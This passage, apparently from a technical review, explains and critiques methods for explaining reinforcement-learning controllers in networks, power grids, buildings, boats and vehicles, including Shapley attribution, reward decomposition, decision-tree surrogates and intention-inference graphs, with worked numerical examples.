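Researchers have two main ways to trace a learned controller's action to its inputs and rewards. Attribution scores how much each input contributed to the action. The other method splits the reward the controller expects into named parts, such as delay and cost. Researchers have tested both mainly on games and small simulations, and a communications network or a power grid is a much harder case.

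### Why infrastructure is a hard case

The research group that produced RFC 9315, which defines intent for networks, has since examined the use of AI in network management. *Research Challenges in Coupling Artificial Intelligence and Network Management* (François, Clemm and colleagues, 2026) describes six characteristics of the problems that engineers hope AI will solve. It is an Internet-Draft from July 2026 and is now with the editor who publishes RFCs. The draft is informational. It records the group's consensus and is not a candidate for an Internet standard.

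Each characteristic also makes a decision harder to explain, as the running example shows:

| Characteristic | Effect on an explanation of the southern route |
|---|---|
| Complexity: the possible configurations are too many to evaluate | The controller may never have evaluated the alternative that the operator asks about. |
| Uncertainty: traffic shifts, and other companies' networks are partly invisible | A sensible choice can turn out badly, so the result does not confirm or refute the stated reason. |
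| Real-time limits: some decisions must take less than a second | The controller may have made hundreds of further decisions before she reads about this one. |
| Dependence on data: measurements are plentiful, varied and often incomplete | A full list of inputs is unreadable, and some of them may be missing or wrong. |
| Existing practice: older control loops and procedures keep running | Another program may have caused part of what she sees. |
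| Cost: processors, bandwidth and staff time are limited | Recording alternatives and computing explanations use resources that the network also needs. |

François and colleagues link explainability mainly to existing practice and treat it as a condition for operators to accept AI. Operators want to feel in control, especially if they are accountable for the network. If emergency calls fail, a regulator may fine the company, and investigators will need to know why the system acted as it did. The draft also compares AI with established network algorithms, which have clear performance guarantees and known troubleshooting methods. Neural networks often have hundreds of thousands of parameters and are very hard to debug, so François and colleagues consider better debugging and guarantees essential.

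Those parameters, or weights, are numbers that the network uses to combine its inputs, and none of them represents "keep voice calls under 30 milliseconds". Engineers may have written that target into the reward, but the finished controller can run without the reward. An explanation program therefore has no stored goal to look up and has to work from the controller's behaviour or its estimates of future reward.

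### Dividing the credit among the inputs

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a payoff fairly among the players who produced it. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, treat the controller's inputs as the players. The share of input *i* is

φ*ᵢ* = Σ [ |*C*|! (|*F*| − |*C*| − 1)! / |*F*|! ] × [ *f*(*C* ∪ {*i*}) − *f*(*C*) ],

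where *F* is the set of all inputs and the sum runs over every set *C* of inputs that leaves out *i*. The term *f*(*C*) is the probability that the controller chooses the action, judged only from the inputs in *C*. To calculate it, the software averages over all the situations the controller meets in which those inputs have their present values. The second bracket is then the difference that learning input *i* makes, and the first bracket is a weight that averages this difference over every order in which someone could learn the inputs.

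Suppose that the network controller has only two inputs, the queue on the usual route and a traffic forecast for the evening:

| Inputs known | Probability of choosing the southern route |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 |
| Queue only | 0.30 |
| Forecast only | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.90 |

With two inputs, both weights are one half:

φ(queue) = ½(0.30 − 0.10) + ½(0.90 − 0.40) = 0.35

φ(forecast) = ½(0.40 − 0.10) + ½(0.90 − 0.30) = 0.45

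The shares add up to 0.80, the full rise from 0.10 to 0.90. An operator who knows that the football match is off would see that the choice depended heavily on a forecast she has reason to doubt. But subtracting the forecast's share of 0.45 from 0.90 would not give her the probability under a correct forecast, because the share is an average over two comparisons, neither of which used the forecast for an evening without football. An engineer has to rerun the controller with the corrected forecast to find out what it would have done.

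Beechey and Şimşek distinguish three things that software can divide among a controller's inputs in this way: the controller's behaviour, as in the example; the outcome, meaning the total future reward the controller would actually obtain; and the controller's own prediction of that reward. An input can have a large share in the prediction and none in the behaviour, for instance if it lowers the predicted reward of every route by the same amount.

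The formula does not include a foil, but an engineer can add one by dividing the difference between two routes' probabilities or predicted rewards among the inputs. If a public holiday raises the probabilities of the southern and satellite routes by the same amount, its share of the difference is zero, and the answer to "why southern instead of satellite?" omits it.

### Splitting the expected reward into parts

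Even a correct attribution leaves out the controller's objective. Reward decomposition addresses this by keeping the parts of the reward separate. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) found that eight of the ten methods that explain an action by its expected reward use this approach.

The method has four steps. Engineers first write the reward as a sum of named parts, here penalties for delay, cost and overloaded links. They then train the controller to estimate the future total of each part for each action:

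*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*_delay(*s*, *a*) + *Q*_cost(*s*, *a*) + *Q*_overload(*s*, *a*),

where *s* is the present situation and *a* an action. The controller takes the action with the highest sum. When the operator asks about an alternative, the software subtracts its estimates from those for the chosen action, part by part.

| Expected future reward | Southern route (chosen) | Usual route | Satellite link |
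|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | −14 | −20 | −30 |
| Cost | −12 | −5 | −45 |
| Overload | −4 | −25 | −2 |
| Total | −30 | −50 | −77 |

Compared with the usual route, the southern route gains 6 points on delay, loses 7 on cost and gains 21 on overload. Compared with the satellite link, it gains 16 on delay and 33 on cost and loses 2 on overload. The main reason for choosing the southern route is therefore overload when the foil is the usual route, and cost when the foil is the satellite link. Saulières calls the full comparison a reward difference explanation. A shorter version, the minimal sufficient explanation, keeps the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. For the usual route, that set is overload alone, since the 21 points gained on overload outweigh the 7 lost on cost.

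This explanation comes closer to a reason than an attribution does, because its parts correspond to aims that the engineers gave the controller. As with a goal-plan tree, the explanation is faithful only if the controller used these estimates to choose its action. Estimates that an engineer trains afterwards may not add up to the controller's own scores.

The table still does not show why the controller expects an overload. An engineer could apply the Shapley formula to the overload estimate and might find that most of it comes from the forecast. Together, the two results would resemble the desire and belief in a BDI explanation: the controller moved the video to avoid an overload, which it expected because of the forecast.

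Reward decomposition also requires a reward whose parts mean something to people. François and colleagues mention training that uses people's feedback instead of a reward defined in advance, and that feedback has no parts to name. They also warn that the internal measures used in learning may match operational aims poorly. To judge how much a gain of 21 points matters, an operator would need some way to convert it into an operational measure, for example the number of dropped calls.

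### An aircraft and a no-fly zone

Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, trained a neural network to guide one simulated aircraft around a no-fly zone. The airspace was a flat square, 40 nautical miles on each side, and the zone was a circle in the middle with a radius of 5 nautical miles. The aircraft had to fly from the top centre to the bottom centre. At each step the network could turn the aircraft 5 degrees left or right, or hold the heading. The network's six inputs were the aircraft's two coordinates, heading and distance to the target, and the two coordinates of the zone's centre.

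They explained the decisions with a saliency map, which is quicker to compute than Shapley values. It shows how strongly the estimated reward of the best action would respond to a small change in each input:

saliency = ∂*Q*_max / ∂*s*.

In the sample flight that Mehmeti and colleagues present, the aircraft curved around the zone and reached the target in about 315 steps. The zone's coordinates had the highest saliency in steps 150 to 200, when the aircraft was near the edge of the zone, and the target had the highest saliency after that. They interpret this as a shift in priority from safety to the goal.

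That interpretation goes further than the test supports. The zone stayed in the same place, so its coordinates were constants and the network could not learn what other values would mean. The network could avoid the zone by learning which positions to stay out of, so a high saliency for a constant may reveal little about how it does so. A simple check would be to enter coordinates for a zone farther to the right. If the aircraft still curved around the old circle, the chart would have misled anyone who took it as evidence that the network was using the coordinates to locate the zone.

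The map also measures only the value of the best action, without comparing it to an alternative (a foil), and being closer to the target probably raises the estimated values of all three actions. To explain why the aircraft turned left instead of holding its heading, the software should take the gradient of the difference between the values of those two actions. The reward in this study would also suit decomposition, because it already consists of separate terms, including a penalty of 200 for entering the zone, a penalty of 2 for moving away from the target and a bonus for arriving. Mehmeti and colleagues plan to add reward decomposition.

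### A battery in an office building

Butt, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Data-driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Methods for Optimal Energy Management in Buildings*, used measurements from June to September 2024 from an office building with solar panels and a battery on a research campus in Karlsruhe. They trained controllers on 80 per cent of the data and tested them on the rest. The controllers decided how much to charge or discharge the battery, using inputs such as demand, solar output, electricity price, weather, and forecasts of price and demand for the next hour.

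To find out which inputs mattered, they removed one at a time, trained the controller again without it, and compared the rewards, which they express as profit in euros over the existing system. The results for two training algorithms, A2C and PPO, differ widely:

| Input removed | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 568 | 223 |
| Battery's state of charge | −294 | −368 |
| Solar output | 357 | 62 |
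| Current demand | 591 | 436 |
| Current price | 31 | 310 |
| Demand forecast | 430 | −9,237 |
| Price forecast | 332 | 212 |
| Humidity | 33 | 342 |

The state of charge clearly matters, as it should, since a controller cannot safely charge a battery without knowing how full it is. The other results are harder to interpret. PPO did better without price, although Butt and colleagues call it a key input for both algorithms. For A2C, humidity seems to matter as much as the price of electricity. Humidity might be a proxy for sunshine, or one training run may have gone badly, and the table gives no range over repeated runs that would help to decide. The figure for A2C without price may be a copying error, because the same value, 31.03, appears for a third algorithm.

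PPO's result without the demand forecast shows why it helps to split a reward into its parts. A loss of over 9,000 euros in a few weeks is hard to believe for one battery. The reward includes penalties for attempts to overcharge or drain the battery, and these probably make up most of the figure, but that can't be confirmed from the total alone.

Removing an input and retraining produces a new controller, which may have learned to manage without that input. Comparing the two controllers helps an engineer decide which sensors are worth installing, but it does not explain to an operator why the original controller charged the battery at two o'clock on a particular night.

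Butt and colleagues chose this method over SHAP, a widely used family of approximations to Shapley values. They consider SHAP unstable for reinforcement learning because a controller's behaviour depends on sequences of situations and actions, but they report no measurement of that instability. They also fitted readable decision trees to the controllers, a surrogate method of the kind covered in the next section.

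### Emergency control of power grids

Power grids were among the first kinds of infrastructure where researchers applied SHAP to a learned controller. After a fault, the voltage in part of a grid may stay too low, and the utility may have to disconnect some customers to restore it. *Adaptive Load Shedding for Grid Emergency Control via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes three ways to decide how much to disconnect: fixed rules, mathematical optimisation and learning. With fixed rules, the utility can easily explain a disconnection by citing the rule's voltage threshold. A learned controller may act faster or disconnect fewer people, but the utility then has no rule to cite when it has to explain a blackout in one district.

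Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) used DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, in *Explainable AI in Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Power System Emergency Control*, according to Saulières, who also lists a similar study of traffic lights. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) later calculated the importance of each input to a controller that corrects power flows on a grid with 36 buses, the junctions where lines meet. They conclude that their method makes the controller more transparent and reliable. It plausibly makes the controller more transparent, but scores calculated after training do not change what the controller does. The scores could make the grid more reliable only if an engineer used them to find and repair a fault, or an operator used them to reject a bad action.

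### Inputs that rise and fall together

A Shapley value can give credit to an input that the controller ignores. Suppose that the queue on the usual route and the load on its link always rise together, and the trained controller uses only the load. Someone who knows the queue can work out the load, and so can predict the controller's choice equally well from either. The probability is 0.10 with neither input known, and 0.90 with the queue, the load or both. Each input then gets

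½(0.90 − 0.10) + ½(0.90 − 0.90) = 0.40.

This result would badly mislead the technician who suspects a broken sensor, because it gives the queue sensor half the credit for a choice the controller would have made whatever that sensor reported.

Software can avoid the error by varying each input independently of the others, which gives the queue a score of zero. But this means feeding the controller combinations that never occur, such as a long queue on an empty link. The controller was not trained on these, so its responses to them may be meaningless. The aircraft study has the same problem. The distance to the target follows from the aircraft's position, so no real flight could change one input while the other stayed fixed.

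Which calculation is right depends on its purpose. An operator who wants to know whether the situation justified the move can use the first, which describes what the inputs reveal about the choice. A technician needs the second, which describes what the controller's computation depends on. Saulières notes that researchers have also applied a variant named Causal SHAP to learned controllers. It accounts for which inputs cause which, so someone has to supply that knowledge. Network engineers already know much of it, for example that load causes queues.

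### Effects that arrive later

Many actions make sense only because of what happens later. In the building study, the A2C controller charged the battery at night, when demand was low, so that the office would need less electricity from the grid in the morning. An attribution for the 2 a.m. decision might identify the low demand and the price as causes, but the operator would still have to work out that the purpose was to save money at 8 a.m.

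Beechey and Şimşek's attribution of outcomes includes future reward, which partly answers the objection that Butt and colleagues raise against SHAP. Their method calculates how much reward the controller would lose if it lacked an input at one decision and then behaved normally again. The loss may be large for a decision that is hard to reverse, such as cutting off a district. But a network controller that decides several times a second could correct the mistake almost at once, so every input to every decision would appear to matter very little. The calculation would be correct for each decision but would miss how much the queue reading matters over the whole evening.

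Reward decomposition has a similar weakness. An expected overload penalty of −25 could mean a small problem now or a severe one in an hour, and an operator with two minutes to decide needs to know which. Saulières describes a 2024 method by Towers and colleagues that predicts the next several rewards separately, which would show when the penalty is likely to occur. Other methods let a user propose a different action, simulate what would follow, and compare the rewards along the two sequences. These suit the operator's question well, but researchers have neglected them. Of the works Saulières reviewed, 13 explain sequences, compared with 90 that explain single actions and 176 that explain a controller's overall policy.

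### Computing an answer in time

The exact Shapley formula needs a value for every possible set of inputs, and *n* inputs have 2ⁿ sets. The two-input example needed four values. A controller with 21 inputs, the number Butt and colleagues give for the building, would need about 2.1 million, and each value is an average over many situations. Exact calculation is infeasible for a network with thousands of links.

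Beechey and Şimşek's FastSVERL does most of the computation in advance. It trains one neural network to estimate the controller's behaviour from any set of known inputs, and a second to output the Shapley values directly. Once both are trained, an explanation takes a single pass through the second network.

They checked the results on a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, with 8 inputs and 53 possible situations, where they could also calculate the exact values. The mean squared error fell below 0.01. For a probability, a mean squared error of 0.01 means being wrong by about 0.1, which is enough to swap the queue and the forecast in the earlier example, so it matters how far below 0.01 the error falls. In larger versions, with 24 to 36 inputs, the second network needed between 710,000 and 790,000 training updates, and the number did not grow with the size of the game. Beechey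 and Şimşek note that they could not check those results against exact values. The second network had learned to match the first one's estimates, which may be wrong.

They also found that they could drop the first network and replace each of its estimates with one randomly sampled situation. This halved the total training time and removed the errors the first network passed on.

If a controller keeps learning, its explanation can describe an earlier version of it. Beechey and Şimşek trained a controller and its explanation together. When they updated the explanation only once or twice per controller update, its error rose sharply during periods of rapid learning. With 10 or 50 updates, the error stayed fairly low. A company that retrains its controller every night would have to plan for these extra updates.

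The time limit may be less strict than it appears, however, because the software has to explain only the decisions that somebody asks about. A controller must choose a route in a fraction of a second, but if the system stores the inputs and the version of the controller in use, the software can spend half a minute on the operator's question while the controller keeps running. Reward decomposition is quicker still, because the controller has already calculated the parts of the reward to make its choice.

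### From small tests to a control room

In the small tests, people can usually see what the controller should do. An aircraft near a no-fly zone should respond to the zone, so a chart that shows this looks convincing. Mehmeti and colleagues acknowledge that errors are easy to spot in such a simple scene and expect explanations to be useful in more complex ones. But a chart that matches common sense is not necessarily faithful to the controller, and in a complex case the operator has no obvious answer to compare it with.

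Few researchers have involved the people who would use these explanations. Saulières counted 238 works directly in the field, and 55 of them included a user study. Butt and colleagues left tests with people outside the scope of their work, and Beechey and Şimşek call user studies and real deployments essential next steps. A later section covers the existing experiments with people. François and colleagues describe a similar gap for AI in network management generally, where most proposed solutions are still prototypes or have run only in simulation.

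Moving a controller to a real network can also change what its attributions mean. François and colleagues expect vendors to train controllers in a laboratory, because training on a live network could break the network. The Shapley formula compares the present situation with an average over other situations. If that average comes from the laboratory, a queue that is normal for this company on a weekday evening may get a large share of the attribution because the laboratory network was quieter. Recalculating the average from the company's own traffic would fix this, if the company records enough of it.

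A more basic limit is that an attribution can credit only the inputs the controller has. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (2021) observes that experienced grid operators rely on knowledge that existing models cannot easily capture. The cancelled match is an example. No attribution will list it as missing, so the operator has to notice the omission herself. The agent in that paper can send her a warning she can interpret, and she then at least knows when to look more closely.

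Some designers of grid software rely less on tracing a decision than on showing its consequences. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) describes a program that monitors the grid for line failures and breaches of operating limits. An assistant built from a learned controller then recommends actions and projects their likely effects, without explaining why it chose them. The operator confirms the action she prefers.

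AI4REALNET, a European research project, covers power grids, railways and air traffic. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) draws on earlier work in the same three fields, including reinforcement learning for railway traffic and visual tools for air traffic controllers. It also cites Miller (2023), who argues for decision support that starts from people's own hypotheses. The network operator could then start with "leave the video on the usual route" and see the evidence for and against it. Reward decomposition could supply some of that evidence, because it already scores the usual route on delay, cost and overload.

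## Tests that infer goals and rules from a learned controller's behaviour

Vendors do not always let a customer run a controller on altered inputs or see its reward. An engineer can still record the situations the controller encounters and the actions it takes, and fit a description in terms that operators already use, such as "when the usual route is nearly full, the controller moves the video". Some methods produce rules that link situations to actions, and others also ascribe goals to the controller. Both kinds of description are surrogates, so their value depends on how well they match what the controller does.

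### Decision trees put into sentences

The most common surrogate is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs in which each answer leads to another question or an action. Saulières lists 34 works that fit a readable substitute to a controller trained by reinforcement learning, and half of them use decision trees.

For the network, an engineer would collect several weeks of measurements and the controller's choices. An algorithm then finds the question that best separates the occasions when the controller moved the video from those when it did not, and repeats this within each group. The finished decision tree might test whether the forecast load on the usual route is above 85 per cent, and then whether the southern route has spare capacity. To explain one decision, software follows that decision's inputs through the tree and puts the conditions along the path into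 a sentence.

Long paths through a decision tree are hard to read as sentences. One path may test whether the load is above 60 per cent, then above 75, then below 90. *From Spoken Thoughts to Automated Driving Commentary* (2022), which explains the actions of vehicles, merges such tests into a single range for each input, so the operator would read only that the load was between 75 and 90 per cent. Even then, a large tree can overwhelm a person with conditions, as *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out. It keeps only the conditions that also appear in a causal chain for the action.

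Gavriilidis, Munafo and colleagues tried the approach on two unmanned boats on the Charles River in Boston (*A Surrogate Model Framework for Explainable Autonomous Behaviour*, 2023). Each boat could wait, travel, survey an area, hold its position, travel on a revised plan or avoid an obstacle. The team collected 5,056 records from ten simulated missions. Each record paired five inputs, such as the current objective and whether the boat had found an obstacle, with the behaviour that followed. The team fitted a decision tree with at most 15 end points to these records. A second program scored the inputs, and a third turned the result into a sentence, for example that the boat had changed its path because of an obstacle.

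Fidelity, the agreement between surrogate and controller, is measured here as the share of records for which the tree correctly predicted the boat's behaviour. It was about 90 per cent in simulation and 99 per cent on 1,331 records from a trial on the river. The higher figure is not evidence that the tree works better on real water, because the trial left out holding position, one of the behaviours that the tree had confused with others in simulation. The boats ran mostly hand-built decision logic, so a learned controller with hundreds of inputs would be a much harder test.

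All the errors in the trial confused surveying with travelling. The software also gave a false explanation in one of the four simulated scenarios that Gavriilidis and colleagues describe, because one input had not changed although the survey had begun. They suspect that the boat's own software used an internal state that was not among the tree's inputs. A tree cannot learn to use unrecorded information, so its explanations refer to the closest recorded input instead.

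Overall agreement can also hide the errors that matter most to an operator. Suppose the network controller makes 1,000 decisions in an evening and moves the video in five of them. A tree that always predicts "leave the video where it is" agrees with the controller 99.5 per cent of the time but is wrong about every decision the operator is likely to ask about. Engineers should therefore report agreement separately for each action, as Gavriilidis and colleagues do, and preferably also for the moments when the controller switches from one action to another.

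An explanation can be computed on a surrogate for the controller, such as a tree that predicts its behaviour. In one scenario, the tree used three inputs to predict the boat's behaviour, while Shapley values credited mainly one of them, the current objective. Both results describe the tree, and even a perfectly accurate attribution computed on it may not describe anything that happened in the controller.

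A tree of this kind covers one decision at a time. *Interpretable Local Tree Surrogate Policies* (2021) builds a tree of the next several steps from the present situation, so the operator also gets a forecast. Its trees stayed close to the original controllers even when they omitted some possible actions, although the measurements come from a simple grid world.

### Symbols for a mobile network

Duttagupta, Jabbari and colleagues (2025), in *SYMBXRL*, describe whole patterns of behaviour in a mobile network. Their software, SymbXRL, first converts numbers into symbols. For each measurement, it records whether the value rose, fell or stayed constant, and which quarter of the observed range it is now in. For example, *inc(users, Q4)* means the number of connected users has risen into the top quarter. The software treats actions similarly, so *const(power, Q4)* means the controller kept the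 transmission power in its highest quarter. Engineers choose the variables and level of detail to suit what they want to explain.

The software then builds a knowledge graph with one node for each symbolic action and an arrow for each change from one action to the next, and weights them by how often they occur. It also calculates which actions tend to accompany which changes in the network.

One of the two test controllers shared radio capacity between three slices, which served broadband, large numbers of simple devices, and traffic that needs very short delays. Duttagupta and colleagues compared a version whose reward favoured broadband with one whose reward favoured short delays. The first kept the broadband slice's capacity at a constant high level about 93 per cent of the time and responded to traffic mainly by changing the order in which it served users. The second changed both the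 capacity and the order more often, but was only slightly better at keeping the queue short in the short-delay slice. They concluded that changing the weights in the reward had not been enough. This finding is useful to engineers because it shows where the controller's behaviour differed from what the reward was meant to produce.

The other controller decided which of seven users a large antenna array should serve at once. The researchers compared two learning algorithms for it. For one group of users, the first algorithm's graph had a dominant node, which represented the largest number of the group's users that the controller ever scheduled together. The controller scheduled that number in 58 per cent of cases, and then had a 90 per cent chance of doing so again. With the second algorithm, it switched between serving few and many.

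SymbXRL's graphs are more compact than those of EXPLORA, an earlier method that gives each numerical action its own node. The slicing controller's graph has 180 nodes instead of 31,752, and the antenna controller's has 75 instead of 128. Duttagupta and colleagues themselves judged how clear the explanations were and did not test them on network staff. A graph with 180 nodes is still a lot to read during an incident, and Miller's survey suggests that its frequencies alone would explain little about a single decision.

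The quarters may also fit badly with her intent. They divide the values the network has produced so far, so her limit of 30 milliseconds could fall in the middle of one. Delays of 28 and 33 milliseconds would then get the same symbol, although only the first satisfies her intent. Categories with a boundary at her limit would avoid this, and SymbXRL lets engineers define some categories by hand.

### Replacing an action with a better-known one

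SymbXRL can also override the controller's actions, which Duttagupta and colleagues call intent-based action steering. When the controller proposes an action, the software searches the record for similar past situations. If a different action earned a higher reward in those situations, the software substitutes it. It uses only actions that the controller has already taken, so it does not push the network into completely unfamiliar behaviour.

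On the antenna task, steering raised the median total reward by 11.76 per cent, compared with 0.07 per cent for METIS, an earlier method that uses decision trees. The steered controller served more users from one group at once and more often left another group out, which reduced interference between them. Steering also let a controller with 68 rounds of training match one with 205, which saved nearly 14 hours.

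The operator can add a constraint in the same symbols. In one test, Duttagupta and colleagues barred the controller from serving user 6 for about 500 steps. Deleting this user from each decision made the reward fall quickly. The steering software instead searched for similar situations in which the unconstrained controller had not served user 6, and chose the action that had produced the highest reward. This kept the reward above that of the original controller.

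The gain in reward is good evidence that the symbols preserve information relevant to the task, but not that people understand them, because METIS could earn less reward and still produce clearer explanations.

Steering does have one advantage for explanation that Duttagupta and colleagues do not discuss. The steering software chooses by an explicit comparison, so whenever it overrules the controller, a log of that comparison would give a faithful contrastive answer, with the controller's proposal as the foil. For example, the log could show that in a similar situation, serving users 1, 2 and 4 earned more than serving the proposed users 1 and 6. But with steering, the operator supervises two programs, and a graph of what the controller did before steering no longer describes the decisions she sees.

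### Ascribing an intention to the controller

Counting a controller's actions does not reveal their purpose, so *Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) adds purposes to a graph of the controller's behaviour, without access to its code or reward. A person first chooses readable predicates, such as "the usual route is nearly full", and the software groups all situations in which the same predicates are true into one state. It then uses a record of the controller's behaviour to estimate how often the controller takes each action in each state and which state follows.

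Next, the person proposes desires. A desire consists of a set of states and an action that would fulfil it there, such as moving the video when the usual route is nearly full. The software estimates the probability that the controller will fulfil desire *d* from state *s*:

*I*_d(*s*) = Σ *P*(*p*) × *P*(*a*_d | last state of *p*),

where the sum runs over every path *p* from *s* to a state in which the controller can fulfil the desire, *P*(*p*) is the probability of that path, and *a*_d is the fulfilling action. If the result reaches a chosen value, the commitment threshold, the software ascribes to the controller the intention to fulfil *d*.

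Suppose an engineer watches the network on 100 evenings. The load is light at the start of each evening and rises on 60 of them. On 40 of those 60, the usual route becomes nearly full, and on 36 of those 40, the controller moves the video.

| State | Times observed | What follows | Probability of fulfilling the desire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual route nearly full | 40 | The controller moves the video 36 times | 36/40 = 0.90 |
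| Load rising | 60 | The route becomes nearly full 40 times | 40/60 × 0.90 = 0.60 |
| Load light | 100 | The load rises 60 times | 60/100 × 0.60 = 0.36 |

The threshold determines which of these states get an explanation. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues measure its effect by coverage and reliability. Coverage is the share of observations in which the software attributes an intention to the controller. Reliability is the average probability that the controller fulfils an intention once the software has attributed it.

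| Commitment threshold | States with an ascribed intention | Coverage | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Nearly full | 40/200 = 20% | 36/40 = 90% |
| 0.5 | Nearly full, rising | 100/200 = 50% | 72/100 = 72% |
| 0.3 | All three | 200/200 = 100% | 108/200 = 54% |

With a threshold of 0.3, the operator always gets an answer when she asks what the controller intends, but the answer is wrong nearly half the time. With a threshold of 0.8, she can rely on the answer but doesn't get one until the route is nearly full. The stricter threshold seems better for supervision, because she can act sensibly on "no known intention" but cannot easily recover from a confident mistake.

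Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues tested the method on *Overcooked*, a video game in which two cooks cooperate to make and deliver onion soup. In one state, a program-controlled cook stood at a finished pot with an empty dish. The software reported an intention to deliver soup, with a probability of 0.82, and a plan to fill the dish, move right, move down and hand over the soup. For another kitchen, the researchers proposed three desires, but the same type of cook never reached a state in which it could fulfil any of them, so the software could not give an explanation.

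The software gave an odder answer to "why fill the dish?", which was that filling the dish had a 0.99 probability of furthering the delivery, with an expected increase of 0.01. A person would call this step essential, because nobody can deliver soup without first putting it in a dish. The increase was presumably so small because the cook almost always filled the dish in that state, and the graph had already allowed for it. The increase measures how much the step changed the forecast, not how much the delivery depended on it.

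To find that out, the software would have to compare filling the dish with doing something else. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues acknowledge that such questions can't be answered properly from their graphs. If the cook rarely or never took the other action, the record doesn't show what would have followed. This is a serious gap for the network operator, who asks why the system did one thing instead of another.

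### Intentions in traffic

In *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs*, Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues (2025) applied the method to 830 short recordings of a vehicle in city traffic. They object that tree-based explanations of driving ignore timing and objectives. Their graph uses eleven predicates, such as the vehicle's speed and whether a crosswalk or pedestrian is ahead. They defined safe desires, such as braking for pedestrians at a crosswalk, and unsafe ones, such as driving towards a pedestrian at medium or high speed without braking.

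The unsafe desires help find dangerous behaviour, but the word "desire" can mislead. The predicate for pedestrians comes from labels in the recordings, not from what the vehicle's software recognised. In this graph, Winikoff's self-driving car, which failed to classify a pedestrian as human, would seem to intend to ignore her. An investigator who accepted that explanation would look for a fault in the vehicle's priorities and miss the one in its image processing.

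A similar problem arises at traffic lights because the recordings do not include the colour of the light. Montese and colleagues therefore assume that every light is red, so a vehicle that correctly drives through on green counts as failing to fulfil the desire to stop.

### Comparing the controller with the best and worst alternatives

In the network graph, the probability of 0.36 under a light load is low mainly because the load often fails to rise, which the controller cannot affect. An outcome can also be almost certain whatever the controller does. In *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023) separate the controller's contribution from the circumstances by comparing its chance of reaching an outcome with the highest and lowest chances available to any reasonable controller in the same state.

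They define two quantities:

agency: σ = *P*_max − *P*_min

intention quotient: ρ = (*P*_controller − *P*_min) / (*P*_max − *P*_min)

Agency measures how much the choice of actions affects the outcome. The intention quotient is 1 if the controller does as much as possible to bring the outcome about and 0 if it does as little as possible.

Take the outcome that voice delay stays under 30 milliseconds until nine o'clock. At 6:40 the best possible routing would achieve this with probability 0.95 and the worst with 0.35, and the controller's own routing achieves it with 0.89. Then

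σ = 0.95 − 0.35 = 0.60

ρ = (0.89 − 0.35) / 0.60 = 0.90.

At 6:00 the network was quiet. The best routing would have given 0.99, the worst 0.97, and the controller's gave 0.972. The quotient is 0.10, but the agency is only 0.02, so we can learn almost nothing from this moment. To combine moments, Cano Córdoba and colleagues weight each quotient by its agency. The result here is (0.60 × 0.90 + 0.02 × 0.10) / 0.62 = 0.87, compared with 0.50 for a simple average.

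In their example, a car hits a pedestrian on a slippery road where a parked truck blocks the view. They required an average agency of at least 0.5 before drawing any conclusion, and counted a quotient of 0.75 or more as evidence of intention and 0.25 or less as evidence against it. Along the path to the collision, the quotient was 0.73 but the agency was only 0.18, because by then the car could do little to change the outcome. They therefore generated similar scenarios with a drier road, a clearer view or a more careful pedestrian. Over 21 scenarios, the quotient averaged 0.84 and the agency 0.50, which they took as evidence that the car meant to hit the pedestrian.

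This was correct, because Cano Córdoba had programmed the car to hit the pedestrian if an opportunity arose, as he explains in *Towards Responsible AI* (2025). The method also gave a cautious driver 0.14. A reckless driver, who disregarded the pedestrian, scored 0.53 and remained undecided after 100 scenarios. But the analysis stops as soon as the averages cross the thresholds, and the first car's agency only just reached its threshold, so the verdict on that car is less secure than its quotient suggests. The method also needs a correct definition of the outcome. Both publications define a collision as being within five metres along the road *or* across it, which would count a pedestrian far down the street as hit, though "or" may be a misprint for "and".

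Analysing the 21 scenarios took over five minutes, which suits an investigator better than an operator. The calculation also needs an accurate model of the surroundings, with probabilities for everything that might happen. Cano Córdoba and colleagues' model of a single street had about 120,000 states. They note that a neural network would first have to be translated into a policy for such a model, at least in the relevant states.

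### One behaviour, many goals

A controller can have a high quotient for more than one outcome. When it moves the video to the longer southern route, voice delay stays low and video latency rises above its limit. Suppose the highest achievable chance of slow video is 0.98, the lowest is 0.08, and the controller's is 0.89. The quotient is (0.89 − 0.08) / 0.90 = 0.90, the same as for the voice calls. On these figures, there is as much evidence that the controller is trying to delay the video as that it is trying to protect the calls.

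Policy graphs have the same difficulty. The 36 moves in the worked graph fit a desire to protect voice calls, but they also fit a desire to save wear on an old router, or to empty the link for maintenance that always happens on busy evenings. The software would calculate the same probabilities under any of these names, because the person who proposed the desire supplied its purpose. Inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for a reward that would explain the observed behaviour, also has this difficulty. A reward that is the same for every action fits all possible behaviour, so researchers need further assumptions to choose between candidate rewards.

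An engineer can rule out some candidate goals by testing a situation in which they would lead to different actions, though each test can rule out only goals that someone has thought of. If the southern route were as fast as the usual one, a controller whose goal was to delay the video would have no reason to move it there, while one whose goal was to protect the calls would still move it. The scenarios in the car example work the same way. When the pedestrian is far from the road, a driver who means to hit her behaves differently from one who merely disregards her.

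The record may also contain too few cases. If the controller moved the video on all 40 occasions when the route was nearly full, exceptions could still occur up to about 7 per cent of the time, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. An operator also can't tell from those 40 cases what the controller does when a cable breaks during a public holiday. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues note that the critical states, where people most need explanations, are often rare. Coarser predicates put more observations into each state, but treat different situations as if they were alike.

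### When a good prediction is enough

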